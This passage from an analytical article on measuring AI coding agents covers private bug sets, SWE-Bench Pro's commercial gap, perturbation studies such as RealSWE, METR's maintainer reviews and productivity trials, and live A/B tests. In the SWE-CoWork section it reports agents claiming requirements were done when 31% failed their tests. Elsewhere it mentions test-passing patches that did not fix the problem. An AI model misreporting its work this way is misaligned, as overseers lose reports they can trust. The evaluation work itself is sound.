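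The researchers then applied the remaining filters and kept 178 bugs. They describe their 150-line limit as the 90th percentile of Google's fixes. That seems inconsistent with a sample in which about 60% of fixes had 100 lines or more, so the limit may have removed far more than 10% of the bugs.

Their agent, running Gemini 1.5 Pro, tried to fix each bug 20 times. A patch counted as plausible if it passed the bug's tests, and as valid if a reviewer judged that it did the same thing as the human fix. The table gives the share of bugs with at least one plausible patch and the share with at least one valid patch.

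| Source of the report | Bugs | Plausible | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks for memory errors and similar faults | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| Automatic checks for tests that depend on their running order | 50 | 68% | 24% |
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |

Machine reports usually include instructions for reproducing the fault. When the agent failed, it had still edited the right file in 53.8% of attempts on machine-reported bugs, compared with 3.5% on bugs that people reported. Across all 178 bugs, the rates would be 52% plausible and 32% valid, but they depend on the mix the researchers chose, which was 100 machine reports and 78 human ones. The last row is the relevant one for a company whose bugs come mostly from customers.

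Among the human-reported bugs, 20 had a plausible patch and 14 had a valid one, so tests alone would have overstated success by 6 bugs. The gap is much wider for the order-dependent tests because the check tries only one order, so a patch can pass without removing the dependence. Some validity judgements may be too strict, since a good fix can behave differently from the human one. The success rates also overstate what a user would experience, because one good patch in 20 attempts counts as a success and somebody would have to find that patch. Newer models would score higher, but the differences between kinds of report are still a reason to score each kind separately.

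### Requests to Meta's coding assistant

Meta's test set, which Jha and colleagues call Harvest (earlier ProdCodeBench), uses the words developers typed to a coding assistant, whereas a tracker records bugs as people described them to colleagues. The filters reduced tens of thousands of code changes to 132 tasks. Most are in Hack, Facebook's dialect of PHP, and bug fixes are a smaller share than features or refactoring. In their requests, developers refer to internal tools without explaining them, or ask the agent to copy an existing pattern throughout the codebase.

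Five models resolved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. The best three, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were within about a point of each other. With 132 tasks, the 95% interval around 58.2% runs from about 50% to 67%, so Jha and colleagues advise against choosing among the three on this evidence. The set was more useful for testing the guidance files that Meta's developers write about their codebase for agents to read, which no public benchmark could have done. These files raised the resolve rate of an agent with basic tools by 6.4 points but gave no benefit to one with better tools.

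Harvest includes only single-message requests where the developer kept code that the assistant had written. If the assistant failed and the developer did the job alone, the request did not become a task. The requests also reflect what people had learned to ask of that assistant, and they may ask a stronger one to do bigger tasks. Jha and colleagues accept that their tasks are probably cleaner and better specified than ordinary requests. The 58.2% is therefore likely too high for Meta's overall traffic, even though every request is real.

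A team can keep such a sample current by logging all requests for a short period, including abandoned ones, and having people judge a few chosen at random. These items need no tests, and they show how much the automatic set leaves out.

### SWE-Bench Pro's private repositories

Private code lowers the risk that a model has seen the answers, so SWE-Bench Pro includes a commercial set of 276 tasks from 18 repositories that Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, bought from start-ups. It also has 731 public tasks from 11 open-source repositories and 858 unpublished tasks from 12 similar ones. Deng and colleagues ran the same models on the public and commercial sets.

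| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |

GPT-5 leads on public code and Claude Opus 4.1 on commercial code. From public to commercial code, GPT-5's score drops 10.2 points and Opus's drops 4.9. The 95% margin on each drop is about 5 points, so GPT-5's drop is unlikely to be chance, but Opus's could be. Both margins are too narrow because they assume that tasks are independent, and tasks from the same repository aren't.

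The public and commercial scores must also come from runs with the same settings. Deng and colleagues report a second set of public scores, from different runs, in which Claude Sonnet 4 reached 42.7%. Morph, a software vendor that copied Scale's commercial leaderboard in September 2026, compares that figure with the model's 9.1% on commercial code, which makes the drop 34 points instead of 8.5. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* announcement uses matching settings and reports 22.7% on public code and 17.8% on commercial code for Opus 4.1.

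Public scores have since risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. Newer models still scored lower on the commercial tasks than on the public ones, at least on the leaderboard Morph copied. GPT-5.4 scored 43.4% on the commercial tasks, 15.7 points below its public score. Muse Spark 1.1 led both lists, but its commercial score was 10 points below its public score.

The gap may reflect memorisation, but start-up code may also be harder for agents. In the previous section's terms, the gap mixes overfitting with a difference between populations. The 858 unpublished tasks could help separate the two, because they resemble the public tasks but nobody has been able to tune a model on them. Deng and colleagues published no scores for that set. Errors in the answer key could also contribute to the gap. OpenAI judged about 30% of the public tasks broken, but outsiders can't read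 the commercial tasks to check them.

A company faces the same trade-off with its own test set, so it needs a second internal team to audit a sample. The set may also be less private than it seems, because requests logged from a hosted assistant have already passed through the provider's servers.

### Sixty bugs, thirty-five usable

Suppose the claims team draws 60 bugs at random from those it closed last year. All figures in this example are invented.

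| Result of preparing the bug | Number |
|---|---|
| No test fails on the old code | 12 |
| The old version no longer builds | 6 |
| The test gives inconsistent results | 4 |
| The report contains customer data that the team can't replace | 3 |
| Usable | 35 |

An agent resolves 21 of the 35, or 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/35), or 8.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 76%. This estimate applies only to bugs that the team can rebuild and test, about 58% of its bugs, and gives no direct information about the other 42%.

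The team can still work out limits on the agent's fix rate. If the agent would have failed on all 25 discarded bugs, its rate on the whole sample would be 21/60, or 35%. If it would have fixed them all, the rate would be 46/60, or 77%. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to roughly 23% to 87%. The team might guess that the agent does half as well on the discarded bugs, which gives about 48%, but it should label that figure a guess.

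Drawing more bugs would reduce the sampling error but leave the gap between 35% and 77% about as wide. Grading some of the discarded bugs would narrow it. Suppose engineers run the agent on the 12 bugs without tests, review its changes by hand and accept 4. That makes 25 successes among 47 graded bugs, and the limits for the sample become 25/60 and 38/60, or 42% and 63%. A few days of review would roughly halve the uncertainty from discarded bugs.

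The team can replace each discarded bug with the next one that has a test, but it should not then report the sample as "60 randomly chosen bugs". It also has to keep counting the discards, since nobody can calculate these limits without that count. Small bug fixes are only 9% of the team's requests, so even a perfect result here would be weak evidence about the rest.

Thirty-five bugs are rarely enough to distinguish two similar agents. Suppose a second agent resolves 17 of them, and the two agents differ on 8 bugs, where the first resolves 6 of those and the second resolves the other 2. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time. If they differed on only 6 bugs, one agent would have to resolve all 6 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The set can still reveal a large difference, or show that an agent fails on nearly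 everything the team gives it.

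## Making benchmark items incomplete, noisy or informal

A company's own records show how a model does on real work, but real tasks differ from benchmark tasks in many ways at once. A perturbation test isolates one difference by changing a single property of each benchmark item, such as its variable names or the wording of the request, and scoring the model on both versions. The right answer stays the same, unlike in the pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions described earlier, so a consistent fall in the score comes from the change.

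### Counting the tasks that flip

Suppose a team rewrites 200 benchmark tasks as short, informal requests and runs an agent on both versions. The numbers are invented.

| | Passes the informal version | Fails the informal version |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the original | 94 | 26 |
| Fails the original | 12 | 68 |

The resolve rate falls from 60% (120 tasks) to 53% (106 tasks). On 162 tasks the result is the same either way, so all the evidence is in the 38 tasks that flipped. If the wording made no difference, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test calculates how often coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven. With b flips in the more common direction and c in the other,

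p = 2 · Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c), summed over i from 0 to c

For 26 and 12, p is 3.4%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The standard error of the drop is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(38 − 14²/200) / 200 ≈ 3.0 percentage points

so the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 13 points. If the team had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of 200 tasks, the standard error would have been 4.9 points and p about 16%, and it would probably have dismissed a real effect.

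An agent's result on a task can also flip between pass and fail when the task hasn't changed. If an agent solves a task half the time, two identical runs will give different results half the time. These random flips are about equally common in both directions, so they don't bias the estimate, but they can hide a small effect. Running the original tasks twice shows how many flips to expect from chance. Running each version several times and taking the majority result reduces them.

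A team that tries many changes will find some "significant" drops by chance. Holm's correction guards against this. With m comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/m, the next smallest below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that fails.

The model also has to pass some of the original items, because a model that fails them all can't score any lower on the altered versions. *RealSWE* reports this problem with DeepSWE, which it considered using. Only 19 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks suited the paper's method, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved none of the 19 even with the original wording.

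### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Programs that behave identically can look quite different. In *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2022) wrote 27 automatic rewrites for Java and 24 for Python and applied them to functions from CodeSearchNet. Each rewrite parses the code into a syntax tree, edits the tree and turns it back into code. They then tested neural models on completing, summarising and searching for code.

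| Kind of rewrite | Example |
|---|---|
| Block | Replace a for loop with a while loop |
| Insertion or deletion | Add unused code or an unrelated comment |
| Statement | Change x += 1 to x = x + 1 |
| Single token | Change True to 1 |
| Names | Rename variables to var_1, var_2 and so on |

Inserting or deleting statements and changing names hurt performance most. In one example, a model summarised a Java method that builds a list of table names as "create the table names for the given table". After the researchers renamed the variables, the summary became "create the types of the types". Models that also received the syntax tree were more robust to most rewrites than models that saw only the token sequence.

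A rewrite can accidentally change what the code does, so a team should run the program's tests on both versions. For example, a Java method might use "continue" to skip empty entries in a for loop, which still advances the counter after a skip. If the rewrite uses a while loop instead, the code has to advance the counter before "continue", or the program never finishes.

A drop in score after renaming variables is harder to interpret than a drop after adding an unused line. Good names carry information, and a human would also write a worse summary of code full of var_1 and var_2. In completion, renaming can change the correct answer, since the next word may now be var_2. An unused line gives a competent reader no reason to change their summary, so a drop there points more clearly to a weakness in the model.

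One response is to train the model on rewritten code, but this may protect it only against the rewrites it has seen. Risse and colleagues summarise earlier experiments by Risse and Böhme on vulnerability detectors. The detectors relied on shortcuts, and training them to withstand behaviour-preserving rewrites only made them overfit to those rewrites. A buyer told that a model is "robust to renaming" should therefore ask whether its makers trained it on renamed code and, if they did, test it with a kind of rewrite that was not in the training data.

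### Code that already contains a mistake

Benchmarks for code completion usually supply a correct beginning and ask the model for the rest. But developers also ask for completions when the code above the cursor contains an error. To imitate this, a team can take functions that come with tests, cut each one partway through, plant one mistake in the first part, and compare the model's completions with and without the mistake.

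Suppose a function should add up the prices in a basket, but the planted mistake subtracts each price from the total. A completion that returns the total fails the tests, while one that flips the total's sign before returning it passes, although most reviewers would reject it and ask for a fix to the subtraction. The team should therefore record whether the model worked around the mistake, repaired it or missed it. The team should also check that every item has at least one correct completion, because otherwise accuracy will drop however good the model is.

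For agents, the code can also change during the task. *SWE-Touch* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which a simulated user edited code the agent was about to change as it worked on SWE-bench Verified tasks. Resolve rates fell by an average of 7.7 points across nine frontier models. In nearly two-thirds of the failures, the agent never noticed that the code had changed.

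This fall is probably close to a worst case, because the researchers placed each edit to conflict with the agent's work. A user who edits an unrelated file would cause less trouble. Even so, it may be a simple safeguard to have the agent's software check for changed files before every edit.

### Code recovered from machine code

Sometimes a program has degraded the code before the model sees it. In the VulDec study described earlier, Grasso and colleagues ran a vulnerability detector on C code recovered from machine code. The recovered code was only about 37% similar to the original, measured by how many tokens must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other.

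This noise made almost no difference to the detector, which had 28% recall and 14% precision on both the recovered code and the original source. Its F1 score was not significantly related to how closely the recovered code matched the original. Grasso and colleagues conclude that the detector had learned the style of its training projects rather than general signs of a vulnerability.

The detector misses 72% of the vulnerable functions even in clean code, so it has little recall left to lose, and the same noise might reduce a better detector's recall more. This detector might also have caught different functions in each version, even though the totals were equal.

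The type of noise also matters. When the researchers replaced their translator with Ghidra, a widely used rule-based tool, the same detector's recall fell to 4%, so it caught about 1 of the 29 vulnerable functions instead of 8. Even if that one function was not among the eight, the 8-to-1 split would give p = 0.039, so the difference is probably real. But Ghidra can't process isolated fragments of machine code, so the researchers first had to rebuild each one into a small program, which may have made Ghidra's output worse than usual.

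### Requests in users' own words

The most thorough test of informal requests is *RealSWE*. It starts with SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents. It takes the first request from each session, keeps those that ask for new code or a bug fix, and removes text that users did not write, which leaves 718 requests. A language model then sorts the content of these requests, and of the problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, into types of information.

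In 88% of the real requests, users gave only the problem, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that sparse. Users wrote 87% of the real requests casually, while 94% of the benchmark descriptions were formal.

The researchers then made several versions of each of 381 benchmark tasks. They first sorted the sentences of the original description by type of information, without rewriting them, and then had GPT-5.4 rephrase the text in a casual style while keeping error messages, code and file paths intact. By leaving out some types of information, they could produce versions as sparse as real requests. The tests stayed the same. Seven models attempted each task three times in both the original and the realistic version.

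| Model | Original | Realistic | Change | Change on bug fixes | Change on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
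| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

The models lost 6.4 points on average, about a seventh of each model's original score. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. But the two models are only half a point apart on the realistic requests. The change in the gap between them had a p-value of 0.04, which is weak evidence when seven models form 21 pairs. A buyer could reasonably conclude that the more expensive model has no proven advantage on such requests, but not that MiMo is better.

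To find out which missing information mattered, the researchers removed one type at a time for four of the models. For bug fixes, "desired behaviour" means a statement of what the program should do instead. For features, "motivation" means the reason the user wants the change.

| Information | In real requests | In benchmark descriptions | Average cost of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% | 8.0 points |
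| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce | 8.9% | 66.9% | 1.8 points for these three together |
| Bug fixes: software environment | 3.3% | 25.9% | |
| Bug fixes: other details | 26.9% | 47.8% | |
| Features: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% | 3.4 points |

Removing the desired behaviour hurt all four models, and each drop was significant after Holm's correction. Removing the motivation had a less certain effect, with a significant drop only for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Casual wording alone made no significant difference in any of the eight comparisons. Users therefore gain little by writing more formally, but a sentence about what should happen is worth adding to a bug report.

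Some of the 8 points probably come from how the hidden tests grade ambiguous requests. If a user asks an agent to stop a crash on empty input without saying what should happen instead, an empty result and a clear error message might both be acceptable. The hidden tests were written for one of them, so an agent that picks the other fails, even if the user would have been satisfied. The researchers reduced one version of this problem by giving agents the function names that SWE-bench Pro's tests expect, but the names don't specify which behaviour the tests require.

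The experiment also gave the agent only one message. Users who get a wrong result usually reply, so the loss may be smaller in a conversation. The experiment did not include the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Those models might guess the user's intention more often, or they might lose more points because they start with higher scores.

The earlier *Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025) also rewrote benchmark tasks as user-style requests, using patterns from real interactions with developers. According to *RealSWE*, this rewriting changed several properties of the requests at once. Such a comparison can show whether realistic requests are harder, but it can't separate the effect of missing information from the effect of style.

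### Requirements that colleagues hold

In some workplaces the missing information exists, but the agent has to ask for it. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) contains 101 development assignments, each set in a simulated company with 26 colleagues who know different things. The agent starts with a handover note, which averages just over 200 words according to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026). The requirements are spread across an average of six colleagues, and across documents and chat histories that sometimes contradict each other.

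The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests for the new behaviour, but completed only 7 and 8 of the 101 assignments. Much of this gap could come from all-or-nothing scoring. If each assignment had six independent parts and an agent got each part right 63% of the time, it would complete about 6% of its assignments (0.63⁶).

Xuan also ran a paired version of the test, giving agents all the requirements at the start. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 points for GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, but the number of completed assignments didn't change. If the failures were spread at random, a rise from 63% to 79% would have increased completions from about 6% to 24%. Nearly every assignment must therefore still contain at least one failure. Some part of each assignment may be too hard even with full instructions. Over-strict tests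 could produce the same pattern, because one unfair test is enough to fail a whole assignment.

Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Agents often failed to follow up when a colleague put off answering. Of the requirements that agents reported as completed, 31% failed their tests, so a team that relies on an agent's handover note should run its own checks.

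### How often the change occurs in real use

The main objection to perturbation tests is that an artificial change may be as unrealistic as the clean benchmark. Few developers name their variables var_1, but a tool like JsNice, which recovers names in minified JavaScript, routinely processes code with equally uninformative names. Because a test's relevance can vary this much between teams, a team needs to know how common the changed property is in its own code before it adjusts a score.

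For a property that makes tasks harder, the loss to expect is

expected loss = (share of real items with the property − share of benchmark items with it) × cost of the property

In SWE-bench Verified and Pro, 26.5% of bug reports leave out the desired behaviour, compared with 94.6% of the real requests for bug fixes. If leaving it out lowers accuracy by 8.0 points, the expected loss from this difference is 0.681 × 8.0, or about 5.4 points. For feature requests that don't state a motivation, the same calculation gives about 3 points.

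The figure for bug fixes is well below the 9.1 points that the seven models lost on average. The main reason is that *RealSWE* used only tasks whose original descriptions contained every type of information, because the researchers could only remove information that was there. Their comparison is therefore between the fullest descriptions and the sparsest, and a typical benchmark description lies somewhere in between. The calculation assumes that missing information has the same effect on every task, so it is only a rough correction.

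The frequencies also depend on whose requests the team counts. SWE-chat contains sessions that developers agreed to record with one command-line tool, and their habits may differ from those of the insurance claims team. The researchers also removed 871 of 1,589 candidate requests, mostly because a language model or a tool had written them. More than 500 of those removed were plans written by Claude Code. Removing them was right for studying how people write, but an agent that receives a detailed plan has more to work with than the 718 remaining requests would give it.

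To apply the *SWE-Touch* result, a team would need to know how often its developers edit the same code as the agent during a task. If this happened in one session out of ten, an average drop of 7.7 points in those sessions would lower the overall resolve rate by about 0.8 points. A team can measure the frequency from its version history and editor logs, usually with less effort than running the perturbation test.

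Changed items also have to look like real requests. *RealSWE* had raters compare original and rephrased requests without knowing which was which, and they judged the rephrased version closer to the casual style of real users 82% of the time. A team can run a similar check by training a simple classifier to separate its changed items from real requests. If the classifier succeeds easily, the words it relies on will show what the rewriting got wrong.

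## Measuring results with reviewers and working developers

A project can reject a patch that passes every test. *SWE-Gate* (2026), a benchmark built from code reviews, describes a case from Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, in which a patch could add the requested feature and pass the functional test but fail a compatibility requirement that a reviewer had raised. Tests also don't measure whether an agent saves developers time. Answering these questions requires maintainers to judge the patches and developers to do their own work with and without the agent.

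### Maintainers review patches that passed

In March 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a study of patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

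Maintainers often disagree about what good code is, so METR also showed them the original human fix for a random half of the tasks. They accepted 68% of these 47 fixes, although the projects had merged every one of them years before. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

normalised acceptance = model's acceptance rate / acceptance rate of human patches

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, dividing by the 68% of human fixes they accept gives a normalised rate of 50%. Test scores need no such adjustment because every human fix passes the tests.

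On average, acceptance was 34.9 points below the test pass rate before normalisation and 24.2 points below it after. Five models on 95 tasks make 475 attempts, of which 265 (about 56%) passed the tests and went into the main analysis. Subtracting the raw gap puts acceptance at about 21%, and dividing by 68% to normalise it raises that to about 31%.

With only 47 human fixes, the 95% interval around the 68% baseline runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Including it would put the normalised gap between about 18 and 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some human fixes, since the code is already in their projects. That would make the baseline too high and the gap too wide.

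The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code, such as verbose changes that ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks, 61 and 63, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

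The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so nobody can tell how much of the pytest gap comes from the project and how much from the reviewer.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance did (standard error 5.5), a difference that is not significant at the 5% level. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The gap narrowed in scikit-learn.

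METR lists several limits:

- **One attempt.** The agents got no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems and doesn't claim that agents are unable to pass review.
- **No continuous integration.** Projects normally run automatic checks on every proposed change, but METR couldn't run them on old versions of the code. It told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests, and asked them to overlook missing new tests, which favours the agents.
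- **Failed patches.** METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. It checked this on 27 issues and found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. With so few issues the true rate could be as high as 19%, and OpenAI's finding that many of these tests reject correct code suggests that METR's assumption is too harsh.
- **Age.** The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

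### Newer models

A later forum essay, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, points out that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models after Sonnet 4.5. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, whose tasks and blocking criteria come from the maintainers of 36 projects. Those criteria can be strict (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program behaves the same either way today, but if someone later changes where the function sends its text, the warning will split in two. The maintainer therefore made this a blocking fault.

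In June 2026 Opus 4.8 led, scoring 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. OpenAI's September launch table lists the leading models at about 53% and 65% on two FrontierCode measures, so progress has been quick. These scores can't replace a repeat of METR's study, because no maintainer reads the individual patches, there is no human baseline, and the benchmark belongs to Cognition, which sells a coding agent. A buyer who wants to know how often maintainers would accept a current model's patches needs to have maintainers review them.

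### A randomised trial of working time

Even a patch that reviewers accept may not save time, because someone has to write the request, wait for the agent and check its work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured how long developers took to complete tasks in a trial at METR. Sixteen developers, with an average of five years' experience on their projects, listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

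Fixing the tasks before the coin flip matters. Studies that count pull requests can show a gain when developers merely split the same work into smaller pieces. Here the outcome was the change in time per task:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The table scales the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

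| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' own forecast before starting | 76 |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but judging by the developers' forecasts, the AI tasks happened to be harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

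The slowdown applies to people who knew large, old codebases very well, and Becker and colleagues warn against extending it to new projects or unfamiliar code. Experiments in other settings found gains. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarises a lab experiment in which developers finished a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster with AI, and three company experiments with 4,867 developers in which AI increased the number of completed tasks by 26%, with the largest gains among the less experienced.

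The developers had worked with the tools for many hours and still misjudged whether the tools made them faster or slower, so a team can't rely on a satisfaction survey to find out whether a tool saves time.

### Why the repeat was harder to read

From August 2025, METR (2026) ran the experiment again with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the original trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

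METR calls this an unreliable signal. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The people and tasks likely to gain most from AI were therefore missing, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers. Participants who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

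*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall, 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. This fits METR's suspicion about the missing tasks, but no reanalysis can recover tasks that developers never submitted. METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout. Assigning by developer would reduce the selection of tasks but worsen the selection of people.

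Experience with the tools can change results too. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two focus days at a company, where an agent did worse with working engineers than in the researchers' earlier, cleaner setting. On the second day, solutions written with the agent were closer to those written without AI in code quality and readability, but mostly not in functionality. The agent did at least as well as engineers without AI on both days for only one task, which was repetitive and which the engineers could specify exactly.

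### Benchmark gains and merged work

Trials of this kind compare AI with no AI, but most buyers are choosing between two models. A comparison between models became possible on June 12, 2026, when a US export control directive suspended access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed the public pull requests of 297 Fable users before, during and after the suspension.

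Hua uses a difference-in-differences analysis. It takes the change in Fable users' merge rate between periods with and without Fable, then subtracts the change over the same dates among 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. The subtraction removes effects shared by both groups, such as that of a holiday.

Access to Fable raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by 1.4 points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five ordinary model upgrades, that share fell by 0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

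The title claims more than this evidence supports. Before the upgrades, developers were already merging about 95% of their pull requests, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who opened the request also merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The merge rate mostly reflects developers' satisfaction with their own work, and it wouldn't show whether a model writes cleaner code or saves an hour. The interval for weekly output includes gains of up to 10%. Hua's explanation, that developers mostly hand over tasks the older model can already do, is plausible and would matter to a buyer, but the study doesn't test it directly.

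Merges are more useful evidence for a buyer when someone else has to approve them, as the claims team's two reviewers and release manager do. Even then, reviewers may not check whether a change does what it was meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that most of the tests merged with them also pass on the unfixed code.

### Offline scores and live A/B tests

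A company with enough users can compare models by giving each model to a randomly chosen group of them. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft did this for the suggestions that appear as a developer types. Each experiment ran for 5 to 14 days and measured the suggestions users accepted or dismissed, and how many of the accepted characters they kept. The team then checked how well five offline benchmarks had predicted the results of 20 of these experiments, across two phases of the project.

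| Offline benchmark | Live measure | Rank correlation, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed editing sessions with reference answers | Accepted suggestions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Replayed editing sessions with reference answers | Dismissed suggestions | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Code completion checked by unit tests | Characters kept for 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Ratio of acceptable to unacceptable suggestions, as a language model judged them | Dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |

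Higher scores on the replayed sessions were associated with more dismissals, perhaps because those models made more suggestions. The language model's ratings were the most useful, since better ratings were associated with fewer dismissals in both phases. None of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With ten experiments in a phase, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be significant even before correction. Microsoft also mostly ran live tests on candidates that had already done well offline, which narrows the range of scores and weakens any correlation. The benchmarks may therefore be better at screening out bad models than these figures suggest.

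User experience depends partly on things other than the model. When Microsoft stopped showing users suggestions they had already ignored, dismissals per user fell by 22%, even though the model was unchanged. A benchmark that scores only the model's output could not have predicted this drop.

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 11 tools that comment on pull requests, using both an expert-made test set and what developers did after reading the comments. The two methods ranked the tools fairly similarly by precision (correlation 0.69), but not by F1. Experts and developers both discount useless comments, while they differ on which problems a tool should have caught, because developers leave some valid problems for later.

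### When the benchmark score is too low

Problems with the test set-up can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples drawn from step-by-step records of agents' runs. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool often improved results by over 10%. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. Overly strict answer ranges in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

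Time limits have a similar effect, because a slow agent scores zero on a task that a user would have let it finish. Safety refusals can count as failures too. According to Hua, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by only 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench largely because one run in five fell back to Opus after a refusal.

Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline part of τ-Bench, where an agent handles simulated customers. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had understated frontier agents' scores by nearly 50% on pass^5, the chance of succeeding on all five of five attempts. Pass^5 magnifies the effect of small faults in the tasks. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 92% of the time has a pass^5 of 66%. If ambiguous instructions cut its success rate to 80%, its pass^5 falls to 33%.

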